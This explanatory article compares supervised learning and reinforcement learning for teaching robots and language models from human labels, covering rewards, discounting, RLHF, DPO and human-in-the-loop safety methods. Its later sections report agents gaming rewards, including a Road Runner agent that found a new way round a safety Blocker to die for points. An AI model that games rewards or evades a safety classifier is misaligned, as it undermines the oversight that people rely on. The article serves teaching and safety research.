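# Learning policies from human-labelled actions: supervised learning versus reinforcement learning

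## Policies, labels and rewards: the terms and a small example

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation a machine may face, or the probability of each possible action. Engineers usually train policies rather than write them by hand. In supervised learning, a person supplies the right action for many example situations, and the machine learns to reproduce those choices and extend them to similar situations. In reinforcement learning (RL), the machine acts, receives a number that scores what happened, and shifts towards actions that have scored well, without anyone supplying the right action.

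Which method suits a task depends partly on whether people can provide examples, scores or both. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, point out that people find some tasks easy, such as reading handwriting or steering a car, but cannot explain how they do them. They can still give examples. Few people can play master-level chess or run a national power grid efficiently, but many more can judge an attempt, so scores are easier to get than examples for such tasks. Many tasks allow both, which lets the designer choose. A labeller is a person who supplies, approves, compares or scores actions. Imitation learning is any method that trains a policy to act as a labeller acts or advises.

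### A robot with three choices

Take a warehouse robot at its start point. It has three possible actions, and each leads to a different run of rewards.

| Action at the start point | Rewards, step by step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the one parcel within reach | 1, then nothing more | 1 |
| Clear the blocked corridor | 0, then three deliveries worth 1 each | 3 |
| Cross the open stairwell | −10, and the run ends | −10 |

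The robot's situation is its state, $s$. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, encourage readers to think of the state informally as whatever information the learner has about its surroundings. For the robot, that might be its location and whether the corridor is still blocked. Its action, $a$, is what it does next. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the probability that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the robot chooses uniformly at random at the start point, each of its three actions has a probability of one third; if it always delivers, delivery has a probability of 1 and the other two actions have a probability of 0. A policy may be a simple lookup table or involve a long computation.

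The reward, $r_t$, is the single number the robot receives for its action at step $t$. Designers choose the rewards, and Sutton and Barto warn them to reward the result they want, not the steps they expect to lead to it. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even if that loses the game.

### Adding up reward over time

The return, $G_t$, is the sum of the rewards from step $t$ to the end of the task. Later rewards may count for less:

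$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor, $\gamma$, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long survey of the field, uses this form, in which the first reward counts in full. (Sutton and Barto number the rewards one step later, but the sum is the same.)

For the robot, delivering has a return of 1 and crossing the stairwell has a return of −10, whatever the discount factor, because in both cases the only reward comes at once. Clearing the corridor has a return of $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3$. With no discounting that is 3. At a discount factor of 0.9 it is about 2.44, at 0.6 about 1.18, and at 0.5 only 0.875, which is less than the robot would get by delivering the one parcel. The two actions tie where

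$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 = 1,$$

and the solution is about 0.54. Above that figure the robot does better to clear the corridor. Below it, delivering is the correct answer to the problem as the designer has posed it, even though the warehouse ends up with one parcel delivered instead of three.

At a discount factor of 0, only the next reward counts, and both the textbook and the survey call such a learner "myopic". A myopic robot ranks delivering (1) above clearing (0), and clearing above the stairwell (−10). It still avoids the stairwell because that harm is immediate, but it ignores the later benefit of clearing. Any test for short-sightedness needs a task like this one, where the best first reward and the best total come from different actions.

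One reason to discount rewards is that their plain sum can be infinite if a task never ends. A discount factor below 1 keeps the sum finite as long as the rewards themselves are bounded. Discounting also favours speed. Murphy gives the example of a task with a single reward of 1 at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that finishes in 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps has a return of 0.84. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a designer gives a maze robot a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The robot never improves, because it earns as much by wandering for an hour before escaping as by walking straight out.

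Murphy also interprets $1-\gamma$ more concretely, as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step. Under this interpretation, the warehouse robot should clear the corridor if the chance of a shutdown at each step is below about 46 per cent, and should otherwise take the parcel. For a task of known length, the designer can set the discount factor to 1.

How far ahead a learner looks depends on both the discount factor and the length of a step. At 0.95, with steps of a tenth of a second, it looks roughly two seconds ahead. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reviewed the discount factors used in earlier research. They were rarely below 0.9 when a program computed the reward, but most projects in which a watching person gave the reward used lower values. Several used 0.7 or 0.75, and Knox and Stone's own earlier method, TAMER, used 0. One such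 project used 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13 per cent of its full value.

### Value, action value and advantage

A return belongs to one particular run. Actions can have uncertain results and policies can choose at random, so what a designer usually wants to know is the return to expect on average. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the learner follows policy $\pi$:

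$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

The action value is the expected return from taking a given action in that state and following $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,]$$

An action value depends on both the action and the policy the robot follows afterwards. Clearing the corridor has an action value of 3 only if the robot's policy then has it make the three deliveries. If the policy left the robot idling in the open corridor, the same action would have a value of 0.

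Reward and value can differ. Sutton and Barto work through a five-by-five grid in which an agent moves at random, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for bumping into the edge. Leaving one square gives a reward of 10, but the square's value is only 8.8, because the agent lands next to an edge and is likely to hit it. Leaving another gives a reward of 5, but that square's value is 5.3, because the agent lands somewhere better. Sutton and Barto advise choosing actions by value rather than reward. The environment supplies rewards directly, but the learner has to estimate values, for instance by averaging the returns that followed each action over many runs.

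The advantage is the difference between the two quantities:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe the advantage as a measure of whether an action is better or worse than the policy's default behaviour. If the robot picks each of its three actions a third of the time, the value of the start point without discounting is (1 + 3 − 10)/3 = −2. Relative to that value, delivering has an advantage of 3, clearing has 5, and crossing the stairwell has −8. If the robot always delivers, the value of the start point is 1, and the advantages become 0, 2 and −11.

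So delivering is better than average under a policy that chooses at random, and only average under a policy that always delivers. This affects training with policy gradient methods, a large family of RL methods that raise the probability of actions with positive advantage and lower the rest. A robot that starts out choosing at random would at first become more likely both to deliver and to clear. Delivering becomes worse than average only once the robot's average return has risen above 1, and from then on training makes it less likely. Schulman and colleagues treat the discount factor as a tool for this kind of training, not as part of the goal. They want the largest undiscounted total, but they discount because distant rewards make the estimates noisy. Discounting reduces this noise but biases the estimates against effects that take a long time to appear.

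The same definitions apply to much larger systems. *RLinf-VLA* (2025), on training models that control robots from images and instructions, uses them unchanged. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, defines the state as the user's query plus the text produced so far, and the action as the next piece of text. It sets the discount factor to 1, so a reward at the end of an answer counts in full for every piece of text that led up to it.

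### Being told the right action, or being told a score

A labeller who knows the warehouse can look at the start point and write "clear the corridor". The label would be the same whatever the robot had been about to do. A reward of 1 is different: it arrives because the robot delivered a parcel, and from it the robot learns what delivering is worth and nothing about the corridor or the stairwell. Sutton and Barto call the label instructive feedback and the reward evaluative feedback, and they regard this as the most important difference between RL and other kinds of learning. (Labellers can also approve, reject or compare actions, which gives the learner less than a full instruction but can still spare it a trial.)

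Barto and Dietterich compare the RL learner to someone hunting for mobile phone reception. The signal bars show how good the present spot is but not where to go, or even which direction to try next, so the caller has to walk about. Any search for the best of several options also requires trying them, because "best" is a relation between them. A person looking up a name in a telephone directory recognises it on sight and can stop, but a learner looking for the better of two actions has to examine both. In Barto and Dietterich's words, it is "logically necessary to examine the inferior alternative". The learner also cannot tell from its score how far it fell short. The robot that delivered one parcel missed out on two, but it could only work that out if it already knew about the corridor.

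A learner that never explores can miss the best action. Suppose the robot starts by assuming that every action is worth 0, breaks ties at random, and always repeats whatever has given the best return so far. If it happens to deliver first, it gets a return of 1, which is more than 0, so it keeps delivering for ever. Counting all the possible orders, half of such robots never learn the corridor's return. Sutton and Barto found a similar result in a larger simulation of 2,000 problems, each with ten actions and noisy rewards. The learner that always took the action with the highest estimate found the best one in only about a third of the problems, and levelled off at a reward of about 1 per step when about 1.55 was possible. Learners that chose at random on 1 or 10 per cent of steps did better in the long run.

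In the warehouse, however, exploring means crossing the stairwell. A robot that chooses at random has a one in three chance of crossing it on its first run, and the chance that it never crosses in ten such runs is under 2 per cent. Even after learning the right answer, a robot that still picks at random 10 per cent of the time will cross on average once in every thirty runs. Somebody can reset the program after a crossing in a simulation, but a real robot may not be able to run again.

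Barto and Dietterich stress that trials need not be random. A learner can use everything it already knows to decide what to try, so a robot that starts with some knowledge of falls could avoid the stairwell. A labeller is an obvious source of that knowledge. Before the robot has moved at all, the labeller can tell it not to cross, so it can learn this without falling.

We can easily turn a labelled task into an RL task by giving the robot a reward of 1 whenever its action matches the label. Hardly anyone would want to, since the robot must then find by trial and error the actions that the labels already specify. Barto and Dietterich argue that the conversion generally does not work in the other direction. A list of actions and their scores does not show which action is right, because the best one may not be on the list.

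The labeller's foresight limits what a robot can learn from instructions, though. A labeller who looks only one step ahead will tell the robot to deliver the parcel, and a robot that always follows such instructions will never open the corridor. Frye and Feige (2019) acknowledge that *PARENTING*, their method for training agents on human input, avoids dangerous trial and error by learning directly from a person's choices, but is near-sighted. With reinforcement learning, the robot can discover the three deliveries even if nobody foresaw them, but it may reach the stairwell first.

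## Choosing what the human labels and fitting a policy to it

A labeller who knows the warehouse can keep the robot off the stairwell by demonstrating the right action, correcting a wrong one, answering yes or no to a proposed action, choosing between two actions, or scoring what the robot has just done. The robot can learn more from some of these labels than from others, and some are much harder to give.

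| Label | What the robot can conclude | What the labeller needs | Can the policy use good actions the labeller would not have thought of? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | This action is right here, and the others are probably worse | To know a good action and be able to carry it out | No |
| Correction | The new action is better than the one it replaced | To spot a mistake in time and improve on it | Only if the robot already takes them and the labeller leaves them alone |
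| Yes or no | This action is acceptable, or it isn't | To judge one action | Yes, if the robot proposes them and the labeller can see that they are good |
| Choice between two | One action is better, though both may be bad | To judge two actions side by side | Yes, on the same condition |
| Score | How good the action is on the labeller's own scale | To judge one action and keep the scale steady | Yes, on the same condition |

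### Doing the task or judging it

Demonstrations need a labeller who can do the task. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, note that piloting a simulated helicopter takes an expert, and that many robots have more moving parts than a simple set of controls can handle. But people can often judge how well a task is done even if they cannot do it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by repeatedly choosing between two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. This took 900 choices and less than an hour. In their other experiments, hired labellers spent three to five seconds on each choice.

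Copying also limits how good the policy can get. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of ways to teach robot hands, treats the quality of the demonstrations as an upper bound on the policy's performance. A policy trained on people's judgements of its actions can outperform those people. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues asked nine people to score a program while it learned an Atari bowling game. After 15 minutes of scoring, six of the nine programs bowled better than their trainers.

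A labeller who judges actions still has to understand why an action is good. In an essay on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano compares agents that do what the user would approve of, would tell them to do, or would prefer. He concludes that all three "only have as much foresight as the user". However, he thinks it may be fine for a person to spend days evaluating a decision that the machine made in seconds.

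Labels also differ in how tiring they are to give. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, tested four kinds of label on 144 people, half working with a simulated lunar lander and half with image captions. Participants found it least demanding to demonstrate or to give a thumbs up or down, and most demanding to mark which part of a landing or image best supported a good verdict. The lander had only four controls, though, so the result does not show that demonstrations are easy on a complicated robot.

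According to *Interactive Imitation Learning in State-Space* (2020), non-experts find it easier to correct what a robot is doing than to demonstrate the exact action. Corrections also give more information than a rating of good or bad. In the robot-arm experiments of *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), robots learned poorly from such ratings alone and did better with corrections.

Christiano and colleagues preferred choices to scores because they found people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) question the popularity of choices. Other kinds of label matched or beat choices across ten simulated tasks. However, a program generated all the labels from the true reward and from expert policies, so the experiment measured how useful each kind of label is when given well, but not how well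 people give it.

### Copying demonstrations

Behaviour cloning is plain supervised learning on a fixed set of situations and labelled actions. For $N$ labelled pairs $(s_i, a_i)$, training adjusts the policy to reduce the loss

$$L_{\text{BC}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The loss is 0 if the policy gives every labelled action a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall. Suppose the robot's policy at the start point gives delivering a probability of 0.6, clearing 0.3 and crossing the stairwell 0.1. If the labeller demonstrates clearing, the loss is $-\ln 0.3$, or about 1.20. Probabilities have to sum to 1, so as training raises the probability of clearing, it lowers the probabilities of the other two actions. The robot therefore becomes less likely to cross the stairwell, even though the labeller never mentioned it.

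*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives the same loss for language models, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). In both cases the loss contains no reward, so the policy learns to copy short-sighted demonstrations just as it copies any others.

### Fitting a model of the labeller's scores

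In Knox and Stone's TAMER method, a trainer watches the agent and presses one key to score its behaviour as good and another to score it as bad. The agent learns to predict these scores and uses the predictions to choose its actions.

The first problem is working out which action the trainer meant. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to score one action at a time. Knox and Stone assumed that each key press referred to a single action between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. An action's credit, $c_t$, is the probability that the trainer meant it. If the press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

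Next, the method fits a model $\hat H(s,a)$ of the score the trainer would give. In the simplest version, a list of numbers $f$ describes each situation and action, and the predicted score is a weighted sum of them, $w \cdot f$. When a score $h$ arrives, the method blends the recent actions according to their credit and corrects the weights in proportion to the error:

$$\bar f = \sum_t c_t f_t, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w \cdot \bar f)\,\bar f,$$

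where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If the trainer presses nothing, the weights stay as they are, since the trainer may simply have looked away.

Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted score. It does not add up the scores it expects later, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered the long-term effects. A trainer who knows what lies beyond the corridor can reward the robot as soon as it clears the corridor, before it has delivered anything. If the trainer has not thought that far ahead, the method does not correct for this.

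An agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted score can still explore. If the trainer keeps penalising a bad action, its predicted score will eventually fall below that of another action, which the agent then tries. Knox and Stone accept that this fails for good actions the trainer doesn't know about. To find those, the agent would sometimes have to take an action that doesn't have the highest predicted score.

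Nine people trained TAMER agents on Tetris, and nineteen trained them on Mountain Car. The Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines a game by their third game. Some earlier programs that learned without a trainer made no progress in their first hundred games or more, but eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines a game. On Mountain Car, TAMER agents beat a well-tuned RL program for the first five attempts, after which the two were about level.

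### Fitting the policy to choices

Parenting, the method of Frye and Feige, skips the model of scores and trains the policy itself to predict which of two actions the labeller prefers. For each stored comparison between actions $a^{(0)}$ and $a^{(1)}$ in situation $s$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i=0,1} \mu^{(i)} \log \frac{\pi(a^{(i)} \mid s)}{\pi(a^{(0)} \mid s) + \pi(a^{(1)} \mid s)}.$$

The label $\mu$ is 1 for the preferred action and 0 for the other, or 0.5 for each if the labeller calls it a tie. Some comparisons come from guidance queries, which the agent sends before it acts, and others come from recorded clips. The clips get longer during training, which Frye and Feige call maturation, but the loss still uses only the first action of each clip.

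Take the robot with probabilities of 0.6 for delivering and 0.3 for clearing. If the labeller prefers clearing, the loss is

$$-\ln\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.6} = -\ln\frac{1}{3} \approx 1.10.$$

Suppose the policy stores one adjustable number per action, and exponentiates and rescales these numbers to get probabilities. One training step of size 1 then raises the probability of clearing to about 0.59, lowers that of delivering to 0.31 and cuts the loss to 0.42. The stairwell stays at 0.10 because the labeller did not compare it with anything, whereas the same step on a demonstration of clearing would have lowered the stairwell to 0.09. To make the robot avoid the stairwell, someone has to include it in a comparison.

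Parenting needs less attention from the labeller than TAMER, which depends on someone watching and scoring throughout. In Parenting, the labeller answers queries about a small share of the agent's actions. However, Frye and Feige tested it with a program that never made a mistake in place of a person.

### Why not infer a reward first?

Christiano and colleagues used choices differently. They trained a reward model, a network that predicts a reward for each step, and then used RL to find a policy that earns as much predicted reward as possible. They assumed that a labeller who values two clips at $R_1$ and $R_2$ in total prefers the first with probability

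$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller who values clearing at 3 and delivering at 1 would choose clearing about 88 per cent of the time. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to other labels, treating a demonstration as preferred to every alternative and a correction as preferred to the robot's own attempt.

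Frye and Feige avoided this route for two reasons. The first is safety during training, because even with a good reward model, the agent would again have to learn by dangerous trial and error.

Their second reason is that comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined. Suppose the labeller prefers whichever clip has the higher total reward, and all clips are the same length. Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both totals equally, so the labeller makes the same choices whatever the constant is. But the constant matters when the agent chooses between paths of different lengths. In Frye and Feige's example, an agent has to get past a box to reach a goal. It earns +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for pushing the box into a corner, where the box would be stuck for good, and 0 otherwise.

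| Path | Steps | Total reward | Total after subtracting 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Move the box safely | 7 | +1 | −6 |

The safe path is better under the original reward and worse under the shifted one, because its two extra steps now lower its total reward by 2. Any constant below −0.5 reverses the order. If the constant is positive and there is no time limit, the agent gets the most reward by never reaching the goal.

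Christiano and colleagues knew that comparisons do not determine the constant, and they rescaled the predicted rewards to average zero. Frye and Feige object that this does not ensure a safe constant. They think the designer would have to tune it for every new task, and that each bad setting would itself be an unsafe experiment.

Their example does not show that normalising is likely to fail, though. The reward averages 1/12 over the twelve steps of the two paths, and subtracting that from every step still leaves the safe path ahead, at 0.42 to −0.42. The order would reverse only if the average reward in the training data were above 0.5 per step, which is hard to reach when only the goal is rewarded. The problem also disappears if every run is the same length, and labellers could determine the constant by comparing runs of different lengths.

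The main argument for a reward model is that it can score actions nobody has labelled. Christiano and colleagues' labellers saw less than 1 per cent of what the agents did. With 700 human choices per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained by RL on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. A policy fitted directly to the labels also generalises to new situations, but it can only predict what the labeller would pick. An agent with a reward model can search for behaviour that scores higher than anything the labeller has seen.

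That search can also find the model's mistakes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the choices at the start of training, some agents playing Pong, a table-tennis video game, learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies were very long. They concluded that labellers need to keep giving feedback as the agent learns.

### The same loss in language models

In language models, the situation is a prompt $x$ and the action can be a whole response $y$. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to people's choices between responses. It then uses RL to raise the predicted reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to replace both steps with a single supervised loss.

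They started from a known result. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a labeller compares two responses to the same prompt. Let $\rho(y)$ be the probability the policy gives a response, divided by the probability the reference policy gives it. Putting the difference in reward into the Bradley–Terry model then gives the loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

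$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \frac{\rho(y_w)^{\beta}}{\rho(y_w)^{\beta} + \rho(y_l)^{\beta}}.$$

If $\beta$ is 1 and the reference policy gives both responses the same probability, the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss simplifies to $-\log\big[\pi(y_w)/(\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l))\big]$, which is the Parenting loss. Frye and Feige had used this special case on small grid worlds four years before DPO was published.

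The reference policy affects the result. Suppose a labeller picks clearing over delivering 88 per cent of the time. Parenting's loss is lowest when the robot, choosing between those two, also clears 88 per cent of the time. DPO's loss, with $\beta = 1$ and the robot's original policy as the reference, is lowest when the robot clears 79 per cent of the time, because that policy favoured delivering by two to one.

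The shift ambiguity is harmless here. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes neither the labeller's choices nor the best policy. Each response gets one reward regardless of its length, so adding a constant does not penalise longer responses.

In their experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at summarising, dialogue and controlling sentiment. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler and more stable to train. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) extends the approach to multi-step clips by treating each choice as a judgement of advantage, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) draws on that method to learn from preferences without fitting a reward.

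### Recent work on the quality of labels

Behaviour cloning treats the labelled action as the only right one, but several papers from 2025 and 2026 make weaker assumptions. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) assumes only that the new behaviour is better than the old, not that it is the best available. If a labeller stops the robot at the stairwell and turns it towards the parcel, the policy should learn that delivering the parcel is better than falling, but the correction provides no information about the corridor. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) uses each correction to define a set of acceptable actions and trains the policy to choose from that set. In simulation and on real robots, this method worked better with noisy or partial corrections and still did well with accurate ones.

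Xie and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models. They give the demonstrated token a weight equal to the model's own probability for it. The rest of the weight goes to a blend of the model's predictions and those of a teacher, another model that has already had further training. For the robot, a demonstration of clearing would get a weight of 0.3. The most informative labels often have a low probability under the learner's policy, so they get little weight. Xie and colleagues include the teacher partly to make up for this.

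The paper's method, Target-SFT, had the highest average accuracy in all ten combinations of model and dataset tested. The average percentages of correct answers for two of these combinations show how much the value of strict copying varied.

| Training | Mathematics (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) | Medicine (LLaMA-3.1-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 22.6 |
| Behaviour cloning | 16.7 | 47.4 |
| Cloning weighted by the model's own probability | 32.9 | 38.6 |
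| Cloning mixed with copying the teacher | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| Target-SFT | 38.1 | 47.7 |

Strict copying added little in mathematics, where a problem often has several valid solutions. It did almost as well as Target-SFT in medicine, perhaps because the demonstrations were closer to the correct answers on the tests.

The choice of demonstrations mattered as much as the loss function. With plain behaviour cloning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 23.9 per cent after training on about 67,000 worked solutions, and 40.6 per cent after training on a different set of about 15,000. That 16.7-point gain is slightly more than the 15.6 points Target-SFT added on the larger set. The other two models tested on both sets also did better with the smaller one. The sets differ in more than size, so these results do not show which difference was responsible.

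Other recent methods choose labels to suit the model being trained. Xie and colleagues describe GRAPE, which selects the demonstrations to which the model already assigns the highest probability, and other methods that train a model on its own correct answers. Selecting by likelihood could be a mistake in the warehouse. If one labeller says "deliver" and another says "clear", this method would keep "deliver" because the robot's policy already gives it a higher probability.

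## Stopping dangerous actions before they are carried out

A robot acts while it is still being trained, so it can fall down a stairwell before learning to avoid it. To prevent this, somebody has to know that the action is dangerous without the robot trying it, and the robot has to get that information before it moves.

### Why a label can replace a dangerous trial

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent can't tell which is which. It can't safely ignore an untried action, which might be the good one, or try it, since it might be the bad one. If the agent can ask somebody who knows, a single answer solves the problem. Likewise, a label can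 teach the warehouse robot about the stairwell, which it could otherwise learn about only by falling.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) limits this argument to model-free agents, which don't learn to predict what their actions will do. Without prior knowledge, such an agent learns to avoid a disastrous action only after trying it or something similar. An agent with a good model of the world might work out the danger from safe experience, just as chemists avoid some substances to which nobody has ever been exposed. An agent could also make its mistakes in a simulator, but Saunders and colleagues point out that nobody can simulate people accurately enough for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

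Fitting a policy to labels does not by itself prevent the robot from falling. An untrained policy still picks actions in situations where it has no labels, and some of those actions may be dangerous. When the labeller compared only delivering and clearing, the probability of crossing the stairwell stayed at 0.10. If the labeller only reviews recordings, the robot has to fall before the labeller can reject the fall.

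### Asking before acting

Parenting deals with this through guidance queries. Before each step, the agent goes through the following procedure:

1. It looks at its immediate surroundings. In the grid worlds where Frye and Feige tested the method, these are the four neighbouring cells.
2. It counts how many guidance queries it has already made in the same surroundings. This count, $f$, is its familiarity with them.
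3. It pauses with probability $p^f$, where the designer chooses $p$ between 0 and 1.
4. If it pauses, it draws two different actions from its policy and asks the labeller which is better. The labeller can choose one, answer "either", or answer "neither" if both are unacceptably dangerous. After "neither", the agent draws again.
5. It carries out the chosen action and stores the answer, which then trains the policy through the loss for comparisons.

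In new surroundings $f$ is 0 and the probability of pausing is 1, so the agent always asks. With $p = 0.5$, the probability falls to 50 per cent after one query and below 1 per cent after seven. With $p = 0.99$, it is still 90 per cent after ten queries and 61 per cent after fifty. Familiarity depends on queries, so the agent cannot make a place familiar by visiting it unsupervised.

One query is not enough to make a place safe. The warehouse robot must ask on its first visit to the start point. If its policy gives delivering a probability of 0.6, clearing 0.3 and crossing 0.1, there is a 71 per cent chance that it proposes delivering and clearing. The labeller then picks clearing without having been asked about the stairwell. If the robot asks with probability $p = 0.5$ on the next visit, it has a 5 per cent chance of crossing without asking. With $p = 0.99$, the chance is 0.1 per cent.

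When a human answers "neither" to the two actions the policy proposes, this protects the robot but may teach it little. Parenting's loss has no label for rejecting both actions, so, as Frye and Feige describe it, the rejection stops them this time without making the policy less likely to propose them again.

The labeller also has to understand the proposals. Frye and Feige recommend asking about actions that mean something to a person rather than individual motor commands, and perhaps showing a video forecast of each proposed action.

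### Deaths in the water gridworld

Frye and Feige tested guidance queries in a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal without falling into water. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, while falling into water gives −1 and ends the run. They trained 1,000 agents from scratch with each of four methods and counted each agent's deaths before it learnt the best policy.

| Method | Mean deaths | Guidance queries | Comparisons of recorded actions |
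|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 2,300 | none | none |
| Direct policy learning, without guidance | 47 | none | 51 |
| Light guidance ($p = 0.5$) | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Cautious guidance ($p = 0.99$) | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

Direct policy learning, which fits the policy to comparisons of what the agent has already done, led to 47 deaths, while cautious guidance led to 0.6. They needed almost the same number of answers from the labeller, 51 and 49 respectively. The main difference is that under cautious guidance the labeller answered before the agent moved. Light guidance led to two thirds fewer deaths than direct policy learning and used fewer answers in total.

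Cautious guidance still didn't reach zero, because the agent sometimes acts without asking, and does so more often as its surroundings become familiar.

These results depend on Frye and Feige's perfect labeller, a program that calculated the exact advantage of every action. The grid world also makes familiarity easy to measure, because any water the agent could fall into on its next step is in a neighbouring cell. In a warehouse, however, two corridors might look the same to a robot even though one has a wet floor. For complicated environments, Frye and Feige suggest using a neural network to judge whether a situation is new.

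### A person who blocks, and a classifier that takes over

Saunders and colleagues let the agent learn from ordinary rewards but had a person override its dangerous actions. For 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher replaced its action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.

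The team then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, on these decisions to predict which actions the person would block. The Blocker replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game running at full speed. To avoid missing catastrophes, a designer can start with a Blocker that stops anything slightly suspicious, then relax it until the agent can learn the game.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to count as one.

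| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 per frame, down from 0.005 |

Agents without oversight had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, the Pong and Space Invaders agents had no catastrophes and still learnt to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

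In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but an earlier version of the Blocker did much worse. Agents can score more points in this game by dying at the right moment, because they then replay part of the easy first level. The early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote, its pursuer, to kill it. The death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate from one every 500 frames to one every 10,000.

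A classifier that blocks dangerous actions can pass a test on the agent's old behaviour and fail later, when the agent does something new. Reinforcement learning makes this failure more likely when catastrophes earn reward, because the agent gets more reward whenever it finds one that the classifier misses. A policy fitted directly to labels is not trained on this reward, though it can still make mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

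### Why penalties alone never reached zero

Heavy penalties alone may not be enough to teach an agent to avoid catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues tested agents that were penalised for catastrophes but, once the person had stopped watching, were no longer blocked from causing them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, so the agent could never gain overall by causing a catastrophe. Catastrophes became much rarer than without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the three games.

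In Pong, the cause was forgetting. Once an agent avoids an action, it stops receiving examples of the penalty, but training on everything else keeps changing its network. Some of these changes make the action more likely again, so the agent eventually tries it, receives the penalty and learns to avoid it again. Even after one agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

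The researchers checked this explanation by counting how many catastrophes a trained Pong agent attempted per game, with the Blocker there to stop them.

| How the agent chooses | Training continues | Training has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Always taking the most probable action made the problem worse while training continued, so random choice was not the main cause. The rate reached zero only when the agent stopped both learning and choosing at random. A Blocker that stays in place avoids the problem because it stops dangerous actions whether or not the agent remembers the danger.

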